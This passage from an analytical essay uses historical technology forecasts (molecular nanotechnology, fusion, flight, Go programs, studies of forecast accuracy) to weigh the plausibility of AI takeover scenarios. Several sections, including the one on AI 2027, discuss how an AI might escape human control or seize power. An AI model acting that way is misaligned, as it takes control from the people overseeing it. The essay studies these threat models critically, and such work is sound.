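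In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, titotal denied claiming to debunk AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, to stop people worrying about how to build diamond. The new term is hardly clearer, because covalent bonds also hold together the molecules of ordinary bacteria.

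### Cells and proteins

Defenders of molecular nanotechnology point to living cells as an existence proof, something in nature that already does what a technology is meant to do. Cells have been building molecular machines, and copies of themselves, for billions of years. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle complain that critics accept these biological machines but then claim that assemblers are fundamentally different. They quote one critic who wrote in 2001 that a robot able to move, recognise its chemical surroundings and copy itself would "remain the fabric of dreams", although bacteria already do all three.

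Cells show that soft molecular machines can work in water, but Drexler's proposed machines would be stiff and dry. A stiff part stays where the machine puts it, whereas a protein wobbles and relies on chance collisions, so a cell needs a system of repair and recycling to keep going. Yudkowsky believes that materials far stronger than flesh would give artificial machines an enormous advantage. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* replies that strength involves several properties, and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of proteins.

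Progress with proteins has been much faster than with diamond. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, achieving much of the first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. In 2025 his group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction. Researchers can now often find a protein that binds to a chosen target after testing a few dozen designs.

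This makes Yudkowsky's first step more plausible than it was in 2008, and it counts against Smalley's view that only a living cell can supply enzymes. It supports the later steps much less. Nobody has used designed proteins to build the stiff machines described in *Nanosystems*. titotal asked how a protein robot would stop two diamond-building tools from sticking together, and no one has yet answered that with an experiment.

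### Too hard, or hardly tried?

The field may have stalled because the goal is extremely hard or because hardly anyone worked on it. There is good evidence of neglect. Almost none of the $21.8 billion went to molecular manufacturing, and the collaboration had one experimental team, which spent less than a year on diamond. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) had participants from several US national laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Brookhaven, but no large programme followed. Smalley's attacks may have scared off some funders.

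But difficulty can cause neglect, since experimenters avoid projects they expect to fail. Work that people did on nearby problems for their own reasons is therefore useful evidence. Scientists in many well-funded laboratories have moved single atoms with microscope tips since 1989, and by the 1990s they could remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon. Yet Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had used such a tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997 to build an assembler, ended up selling equipment that draws patterns on silicon by removing hydrogen.

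This evidence suggests that difficulty, more than neglect, explains the lack of progress on diamond machines. The one team that tried to build them could not reliably see the surface it was meant to build on, and a large neighbouring field has not got much further in three dimensions with easier materials. Neglect may still explain the slow progress of molecular manufacturing in general, because protein research received decades of money and effort and has produced results. An AI could make up for neglect by working harder than people did, but it could not get past slow experiments so easily. A takeover scenario that gives the AI a week needs an explanation of how it would do so.

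## What separates the technologies that came from those that did not

Slow experiments held back both nanotechnology and fusion power. If a feature like this reliably separated the technologies that arrived from those that didn't, people could use it to judge AI instead of exchanging examples. The table compares nine well-known claims, starting with the three dismissals.

| Claim | What was wrong | Example in nature | Measured progress beforehand | Testing | Years until it happened (years forecast) |
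|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Newcomb, 1901: no practical flying machine without a great discovery | Feasibility | Birds | Yes, in gliders, models and engines | Quick and cheap | 2 |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933: atomic power is moonshine | Feasibility | None that anyone knew of | None towards a chain reaction | Cheap at first, then very expensive | 9 |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years until a program wins at Go without a head start | Timing | Human players | Yes | Very quick and cheap | 1 (10) |
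| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion | Timing | Human players | A little | Cheap, but computers were slow | 40 (10) |
| Sergey Brin, 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people | Timing | Human drivers | Yes | Slow for rare dangers | 8 (5) |
| Homi Bhabha, 1955: usable fusion power | Timing | The sun | Little by 1955, then rapid until the 1990s | Very slow and expensive | 71 so far (20) |
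| Eric Drexler, 1995: molecular nanotechnology | Timing | Cells | Little | Slow | 31 so far (20) |
| Lewis Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | Consequence (price) | None | Working reactors, but no such prices | Slow and expensive | 72 so far |
| Moulton Taylor, 1950s: enough buyers to mass-produce a flying car | Adoption | None | Yes, a certified aircraft | Fairly quick | About 70 so far |

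The promoters were wrong about dates, prices or customers, and nobody has shown that any of their technologies is impossible.

Nine hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule. Suppose we sort six technologies, three that came early and three that came late, by tossing a coin for each. The chance that the coin separates the two groups perfectly is 1 in 32. Someone who tries ten such meaningless rules has a 27% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

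### Existence proofs

People who expect superintelligence often argue that brains already think, so a machine can too. Birds supported the same argument for flight, as the sun did for fusion power and cells did for nanotechnology. The aeroplane came two years after Newcomb's article, but fusion power and Drexler's machines have still not arrived, so a natural example is not enough to predict whether a technology will come. A technology can also arrive without a known natural example. Fermi built a nuclear reactor thirty years before anyone discovered the natural one in Gabon.

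Engineers often want something different from what nature provides. The sun shows that fusion works, but its centre releases only about 280 watts per cubic metre, and it is bright because it is enormous. ITER's designers want about 600,000 watts per cubic metre, so the sun is not evidence that fusion can work in a building.

The brain is closer to what AI companies want, because it already does the mental work in question on about 20 watts. Its existence means that human-level AI is almost certainly possible in principle, but not that it will arrive by any particular date. There is no example of a superintelligence in nature. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, so it would be surprising if nothing could think better, but this inference is less certain than an existence proof.

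### Visible progress

Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, so anyone who extended the trend could have roughly predicted AlphaGo. But the power of fusion experiments rose 100 million-fold in about twenty years and then stalled short of breakeven. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, arrived without a trend that pointed to them. Korzekwa notes that the energy in a given weight of conventional explosive rose by only 20% in the century before 1945.

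Korzekwa found that rapid or accelerating progress usually came before a major advance. He considers this one of his weaker patterns and suggests it may simply reflect that almost all technology was accelerating in the two or three centuries he looked at. Because he studied inventions that arrived, his findings can't show how often progress accelerates without producing a major advance.

Visible progress is a better sign that a technology will arrive when people measure the goal itself. A Go program that keeps needing fewer handicap stones must eventually beat the champion. In contrast, a fusion machine's output is weak evidence of what its electricity will cost, and the van that steered itself for 98% of a trip across America in 1995 had not dealt with the rare situations that matter most. Measured progress in AI is very fast, but most of the measurements are test scores. These are good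 evidence that next year's systems will be better but much weaker evidence that superintelligence is close, because nobody knows what score would indicate it.

A lack of progress can mislead too. A commenter on Korzekwa's post points out that the height of buildings did not track what the technology of the time allowed. The commenter doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because its most worrying abilities are worth far more than a taller building.

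Disagreement among experts is also a poor guide to whether a technology will arrive. Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about what would work right up until an invention succeeded, and that few people in the race to build a laser expected the winning design to be viable. But Drexler and Smalley also disagreed about assemblers, which still don't exist. Neither sceptics nor believers can therefore infer from disputes among AI researchers whether superintelligence is near or far away.

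### Quick, cheap tests

Engineers learn by building something, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. A technology that needs a hundred rounds of this will take about four years to develop if each round takes two weeks, but a thousand years if each round takes ten years.

This rule fits the cases better than the other two. The Wrights tried some 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, and AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in three days. Fusion researchers can wait ten or twenty years for a new machine. The laser is another quick case. According to Korzekwa, Theodore Maiman built the first one while his competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

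The rule has exceptions. Chess programs were cheap to test, but took forty years to beat the world champion because early computers were slow. The atomic bomb arrived quickly despite its expense because a government at war spent $2 billion on it. Szilard's early experiments were also cheap, but he spent years testing the wrong elements. Quick testing helps most when people already know roughly what to test.

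AI is on both sides of this rule. A computer can often check a program or a mathematical proof within seconds, so an AI can practise these much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. Decisions about how to manage a company or run a laboratory may take months to show results. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build AGI without feedback from the real world. It examines the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. If AGI needs that feedback, it could develop more like driverless cars than like AlphaGo Zero. The biggest uncertainty is how far skills learned from quick tests carry over to slow, messy work, and the historical cases cannot settle that.

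### Kokotajlo's birds and planes

Many sceptics accept that the brain shows general intelligence is possible, but think it is too complex, mysterious or efficient for anyone to match soon. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that these qualities are almost no evidence about how hard it is to build *transformative AI*, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

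He argues that evolution would favour a small brain with many instincts and specialised parts even if a much larger and simpler network could think just as well. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, and a childhood ten times as long would give a child far more chances to die before reproducing. Suppose the chance of seeing a brain as intricate as ours is 95% if transformative AI is easy to build and 99% if it is hard. Seeing such a brain then multiplies the odds that transformative AI is easy to build by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which hardly changes them.

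A doubter of powered flight in the 1890s could have pointed out that nobody understood how birds soar without flapping or keep their balance. Kokotajlo guessed that these mysteries mattered less than an engine's power relative to its weight. He then had an assistant collect figures for old engines, and found that their power-to-weight ratio had reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade. For AI, the corresponding quantities would be the size of a neural network and the length of its training. An imaginary optimist in the essay expects human-level AI within a few years of when computers can train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo calls flight only weak evidence for this.

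Langley's failure is the obvious objection. According to Google Arts & Culture, the engine that Manly built for him had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906, yet his machine crashed nine days before the Wrights flew. The power needed for level flight shows what a better engine can and cannot do:

P = W × v / (R × e)

where W is the aircraft's weight, v its speed, R the ratio of its lift to its drag and e the share of the engine's power that the propellers turn into useful thrust. If either the wings or the propellers are half as good, the aircraft needs twice the power, and Manly's engine had power to spare. This supports Kokotajlo's claim about the decade. But the formula leaves out control. In 1914 pilots tried Langley's rebuilt machine with an 80-horsepower engine and could turn it by only a few degrees, while the Wrights' second machine had flown four complete circles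 with 18 horsepower.

Kokotajlo made a mistake about control himself. He argued that engines a hundred times as powerful would have made flight possible with very simple designs, and proposed a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. Kokotajlo still endorses the essay, but said the embarrassment led him to give somewhat more weight to the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

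The choice of example matters even more. Another reader rewrote the essay's dialogue to be about fusion. In this version, an optimist says that temperature and pressure are the key quantities and that any loss of control just requires better magnets, but the optimist would have been wrong for decades. A third reader objected that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved only once. This may mean that intelligence is harder to produce, or that a large brain is rarely useful enough to justify the extra food it needs.

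Kokotajlo thinks a better argument from the brain would have to show that transformative AI needs some property of the brain and that researchers won't find that property soon after their networks are large enough. His example is learning from little data. If an AI needed much more experience than a person to learn to lead an army, it would make many serious mistakes, and the world might have changed by the time it had enough experience. He was not convinced by this argument, but he later added in its favour that networks that need more data also need more computing power, so AI that arrives soon must learn efficiently even if later AI need not.

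Sceptics still cite the brain. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a reply to Kokotajlo's prediction that leading laboratories may trigger a dangerous cascade by 2027, points to its complexity, plasticity and social learning. By Kokotajlo's test, complexity is almost irrelevant, but social learning could matter if an AI cannot gain the same knowledge from text. Builders can also learn from nature. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* describes how the Wrights studied birds before testing their ideas in a wind tunnel, and argues that AI is similarly closer to a brain than to an ordinary algorithm.

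Forecasts based on the brain have had mixed results. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited her report with predicting the current AI boom, but judged that its main forecast, of AGI around the 2050s, now seemed implausibly late. This favours Kokotajlo over people who thought the brain's complexity made such comparisons useless, but it does not confirm his optimist's timetable, because nobody has yet built AGI.

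### Physical limits in place of precedents

The forum commenter who preferred studying atomic masses to studying history made similar suggestions for other technologies. For flight, he proposed studying how air flows, and for AI, the *Landauer limit*, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information.

Atomic masses were an excellent guide to the power of a bomb. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, about 0.09% of its mass turns into energy. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram therefore releases

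0.0009 × 1 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules

or as much as 19,000 tons of TNT. No design can get more than this from splitting a kilogram of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, so its limit was around 1.2 million tons. It actually released about 15,000 tons, a little over 1% of that.

But the masses did not show whether anyone could release the energy, or when, and that was what Rutherford had doubted.

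The Landauer limit is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. It has roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the limit allows each of them more than 30 million bits per second.

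Physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy doubt that the brain does anything like this much computation. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects estimates based on the limit to be far too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit. Jared Kaplan, in another interview, compares the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still finds it a helpful answer to people who say we have no idea how much computation the brain performs.

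Some writers use physical limits to argue about how suddenly AI could improve. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already highly efficient. If it is near the practical limits, an AI that matches it will have little room for a sudden leap. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell replied that a synapse needs far more energy than a simple switch because it multiplies and adds signals of varying strength, and that moving signals uses most of the energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects, among other things, that Cannell assumes a machine must do arithmetic in a wasteful way when it could use ordinary digital logic. If that is right, he has repeated Newcomb's mistake of treating the limits of one design as a law of nature.

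Even if Cannell is right about the brain, a limit on the energy per operation does not limit the number of operations. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The limit also does not account for how well a program uses its operations. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, although it ran on far less hardware. A reply to *Brain Efficiency* argues that the first step towards rapid self-improvement is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's, whatever the hardware's efficiency.

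A limit on a bomb's energy also roughly limits its destructive power, because explosions of the same energy do roughly the same damage whoever designed the bomb. Nobody can calculate how many people an AI could persuade, or which wars it could win, from the number of bits it processes, because the results depend on its methods and on what its opponents do. The physical limits on computing are well above what a machine would need to outthink people, but we cannot work out from them whether such a machine could take control from people.

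## What counted samples of technology forecasts show

Measuring how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology, or how often promoters rightly promise one, requires collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out and counting how many were correct. Researchers have done this several times for promises and found between 14% and 76% correct. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

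### Why famous mistakes mislead

An invented example shows what goes wrong when people choose cases by their outcomes. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 ideas, of which 100 eventually arrive and 900 fail. Experts dismiss 30 of the ideas that arrive and 450 of those that fail. Promoters promise 80 of the ideas that arrive and 300 of those that fail.

| Invented ideas | Arrive | Fail | Total | Share that arrive |
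|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed them | 30 | 450 | 480 | 6% |
| Experts did not dismiss them | 70 | 450 | 520 | 13% |
| Promoters promised them | 80 | 300 | 380 | 21% |
| Promoters did not promise them | 20 | 600 | 620 | 3% |
| All ideas | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Ideas in general arrive 10% of the time. Ideas that experts dismissed arrive only 6% of the time, and ideas that promoters promised arrive 21% of the time, about twice the base rate. Experts' dismissals are therefore worth taking seriously, even though a critic can collect 30 genuine quotations from experts who were wrong. Promises also remain informative, despite 300 broken ones.

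The 30 quotations would look exactly the same if the experts had no judgement at all. Suppose they had dismissed only 90 of the failures instead of 450. Then 30 of the 120 ideas they dismissed would arrive, or 25%, and an investor should be pleased to hear that an expert had called an idea impossible. The general rule is

odds after a dismissal = odds before × (share of arrivals dismissed / share of failures dismissed)

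In the first version, the odds fall from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 15, because 0.30/0.50 is 0.6. In the second, they rise to 1 to 3, because 0.30/0.10 is 3. A list of mistaken dismissals contains only the 30 successes that experts dismissed. Nobody publishes lists of experts who correctly said that something would not work, so the reader can't calculate the share of failures that experts dismissed. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the same point in 1979, when he wrote that people laughed at Bozo the Clown as well as at Columbus and the Wright brothers.

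### How often promised technologies arrive

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the most respected books of professional futurism and lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the two men had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. The experts gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their worst to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

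Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the opinions that these innovations were on their way. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, finds good evidence in the book that they did not mean something weaker. The book follows the hundred innovations with a list of 25 "less likely" ones, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one on, is a probability of 5/6, or 83%. If the second list was less likely than the first, they must have put the first hundred above 83%, but fewer than half of those came true.

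It is still hard to say whether 45% is a poor score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Many of the forecasts are also vague, and averaging the grades can hide disagreement about them. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, which meant "not yet", it would average 2 and count as accurate even though half the judges thought it had not happened.

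Military forecasters appear to have done far better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

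Part of the reason is a generous definition of success. A weapon counted as soon as anyone in a technologically developed country had fully tested one, put one on sale or begun to try one out, even if no army had adopted it. By that standard, a flying car would have counted in the 1950s, when Moulton Taylor had a certified one for sale. But Kott and Perconti also made the test harder by removing the forecasts' conditions, so a statement that something was possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available. Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other, so they could not all be right. For example, one says that no aircraft or ground vehicle will carry laser weapons, while another says that an aircraft's laser will be able to destroy other aircraft.

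In a 2013 study summarised by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found much lower success rates. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a prediction made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. If the technology had arrived in 2010, they would have counted the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. We should therefore expect forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year to have a success rate closer to 14%, while a claim that some new machine will exist at some point within thirty years is much more likely to come true.

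These forecasters mostly made predictions as part of their work. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people do when they merely speculate. He believes advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics had told him that long-range prediction was hopeless. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from their fiction rather than from accurate predictions.

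Arb searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews by Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein, roughly a third of their non-fiction, and graded their predictions about events at least thirty years ahead. Clarke was right in 47% of 277 clear cases, Asimov in 44% of 52 and Heinlein in 32% of 60. These figures leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. If we count those as misses, the scores fall to 40%, 35% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each of these its author's average time horizon, and must therefore have graded some predictions as wrong that came true later.

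Clarke accused other people of failures of nerve, but he was sometimes too bold himself. In 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. In 1960 he imagined that fusion reactors might power huge factories extracting metals from seawater before the end of the century. Still, he was right in 14 of the 24 clear cases that Arb rated as difficult, compared with 1 of 17 for Heinlein.

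Karnofsky considers the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post, summarises a detailed review by the programmer Dan Luu, who thinks futurists have done quite badly and that this should lower our trust in present attempts to look decades ahead. The two could grade most of the predictions the same way and still judge the record differently, because neither has a baseline for how many an ordinary well-informed person would have got right.

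The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record shows how quickly forecasts can lose accuracy as they look further ahead. According to Karnofsky, independent graders found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false. Of his 1999 predictions for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Some of the failed predictions may still come true, since Kurzweil tends to expect developments too early.

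### Computers were easier to predict

Two of these studies found that forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. According to Albright's paper, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave an average score of 0.87 to forecasts about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 to forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

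Albright argues that forecasts about computers and communications succeeded because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. This supports people who expect rapid progress in AI, because AI runs on computers and its improvement also follows measured trends. But the successful forecasts mainly concerned faster and more widespread versions of existing technology. Herbert Simon had the same trend to look at in the same decade, and he wrongly predicted that machines would do any work a man can do by 1985.

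The gap also matters for takeover scenarios that need new physical technology. A forecast that an AI will break into computer networks belongs to the group that has been accurate, while a forecast that it will build its own factories, or Drexler's molecular machines, belongs to the group that has been less so.

### How often progress jumps

A fast AI takeover requires AI to improve enormously within days or months. AI Impacts investigated sudden jumps in other technologies and measured each one in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

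AI Impacts (2019) examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them, or 32%, contained at least one jump of a hundred or more years' progress that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. The true share for technology in general is almost certainly lower, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected around ninety suggestions of sudden progress, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts. In a separate count, the post *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

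The 32% figure is the share of trends that jumped at some point in the history AI Impacts looked at, which covers thousands of years for some trends. Trends averaged one such jump per thousand years. That rate is probably too low for modern times, since it includes long ancient periods with little data and little change.

Ten events caused all the large, clear jumps, and they differ greatly in importance. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years before its owners sold it, and it later laid telegraph cable. The size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend the researcher assumes. The Great Eastern was about four centuries ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the accelerating growth of warships was the real trend.

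The list also includes nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but their increasing speed did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected sixteen years of improvement at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because a missile must travel very fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

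Something like this could happen with AI. If a program can do nineteen of the twenty steps in a research project, people still have to do the remaining step, which limits how fast the work goes. A small improvement that lets the program do that step too may suddenly speed up the whole project. People would have some warning if they measured the steps separately, but not if they only counted the projects the program had finished alone.

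AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. It was the only famous advance in AI software besides chess that AI Impacts checked, and it did not count as a jump because it was less than ten years ahead of the trend. But that trend consisted of only two earlier years of results, which is a weak basis for estimating what progress would have been without AlexNet.

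### Whether hyped technologies recover

Since 1995 the consultancy Gartner has published a yearly chart called the hype cycle. It places new technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a plateau of ordinary use. If every technology followed this curve, an AI winter or a fall in investment should not reassure sceptics, because AI would eventually recover.

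The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle is mixed. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all the stages before they were widely accepted. But Dedehayir and Steinert, in *The hype cycle model* (2016), looked for the cycle in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of the charts (introduced in Machine Learning Times, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, 2016). Gartner's first chart showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades more. Mullany also concluded, as *Worth Reading* (2020) summarises him, that many technologies die, and that people failed to notice some major ones even as they became mainstream.

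The Economist attempted a count in August 2024, when investors were losing some enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that disappoint never recover. Disappointment is thus a bad sign, though a large share, about 40%, do recover.

These estimates depend on how long the person counting waits for a technology to recover. Someone counting in 1975 or 1990 could reasonably have listed AI among the technologies that did not. A technology that disappears from a chart may also have been renamed or have succeeded as part of something else. The count measures adoption, so it is not evidence about whether the next AI model could be dangerous.

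### Forecasts about AI

*How We're Predicting AI*, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were made in 1960 or 2010. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

This collection cannot provide an accuracy rate for AI forecasts because most of the predicted dates were still in the future, but it suggests that the forecasters knew very little about the date. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant to be refuted quickly. The result counts equally against a sceptic who confidently predicts a date at the end of the century, because nobody has shown that such forecasters have better information.

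More recent forecasts are easier to grade because they have short deadlines and give probabilities. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on AI tests a year later. They expected the best program to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions for school students, but it solved 50%. They made a smaller error on robustness, a program's resistance to inputs altered to fool it, which improved more slowly than they expected. The attacks on KataGo exposed a lack of robustness in a Go program.

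The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants included 89 superforecasters, who had very good records in earlier contests, and 80 specialists, some of them in AI. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal score.

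One unlikely event does not discredit a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But results on the institute's three other questions about AI tests were also better than most participants had expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the four surprises are better described as one large mistake about how fast these models would improve.

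They were too pessimistic about software but too optimistic about heavy equipment, which fits the difference Albright found in forecasts from 1967. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The institute also found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on these short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. People who foresaw the mathematics results have earned some trust about next year's tests, but no special authority on whether AI will escape human control. The superforecasters, who on average thought extinction by AI much less likely than the specialists did, cannot rely on their general reputation either, because they did badly on questions about AI.

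Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI company automating its own research during 2027 and losing control of the resulting AI. In February 2026 they compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that the scenario places 24 months away would take about 37 months.

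The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proven wrong and for publishing the result. But they graded their own work, and one year is too short to tell whether the pace is steady. The scenario assumes that AI will speed up its own development, so progress could be slower than predicted at first and then catch up. If that acceleration does not come, the gap between predicted and actual progress will grow every year.

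Forecast dates for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts together, have also moved in both directions. In 2020 its forecasters typically expected such a system to be decades away. By early 2025 their median date was about 2031, and by the end of that year it had moved later, to about 2033. This change does not prove the earlier forecast wrong, since 2031 has not come yet. But forecasters who use their information well should not revise their dates in a predictable direction, because they should already have made any change that could be foreseen. The long shift toward earlier dates between 2020 and 2023 looks like slow learning, and the reversal in 2025 suggests that some forecasters had overcorrected.

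Sceptics and believers can each cite the part of this record that supports their view. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests with clear answers. Most of their overestimates were about how soon AI would do whole jobs in the real world, and Brooks's cautious predictions about driverless cars and robots did well in this area too. A takeover would require AI to succeed at this second kind of task.

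### The dismissals nobody has counted

No study measures how often experts are wrong when they confidently dismiss a technology, which is the number people need when they quote Newcomb and Rutherford. Nearly all the forecasts in these samples are predictions that something will happen. Kott and Perconti did not look for technologies that arrived without appearing in any of the forecasts, and they consider this perhaps their most serious limitation. They argue that failing to foresee a weapon can hurt a country as badly as preparing for one that never comes.

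In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care, and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72%, were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the group probably had some skill. But the score combines predictions that something would happen with predictions that it wouldn't, and changes in health care are a poor guide to claims about what machines can do.

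Dismissals are harder to count than promises because waiting can never confirm that a technology is impossible, although its arrival would refute the claim. Smalley wrote in 2001 that Drexler's robots would never exist, and that claim could remain unsettled in 2100. To count dismissals fairly, a researcher would have to assign each one a deadline that its author didn't set.

Easy dismissals would also distort the result. Heinlein got some of his few correct marks by predicting that nobody would travel through time. An expert could build an excellent record by rejecting perpetual-motion machines, but that record wouldn't help anyone judge the expert's claims about AI. Experts also rarely reject an idea in print unless someone is promoting it, so most surviving dismissals concern ideas that at least a few people took seriously.

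Researchers could still do a useful study by going through old scientific and engineering journals, recording every claim that a proposed device was impossible or at least fifty years away, and checking what became of the device. They could also record the reason for each claim, and separate claims based on a law of nature from those based on the materials, engines or computers of the day. The history of flight suggests that the second kind of claim has been wrong more often, but flight is one famous case, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for forgotten dismissals.

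## Which reference class an AI takeover belongs to

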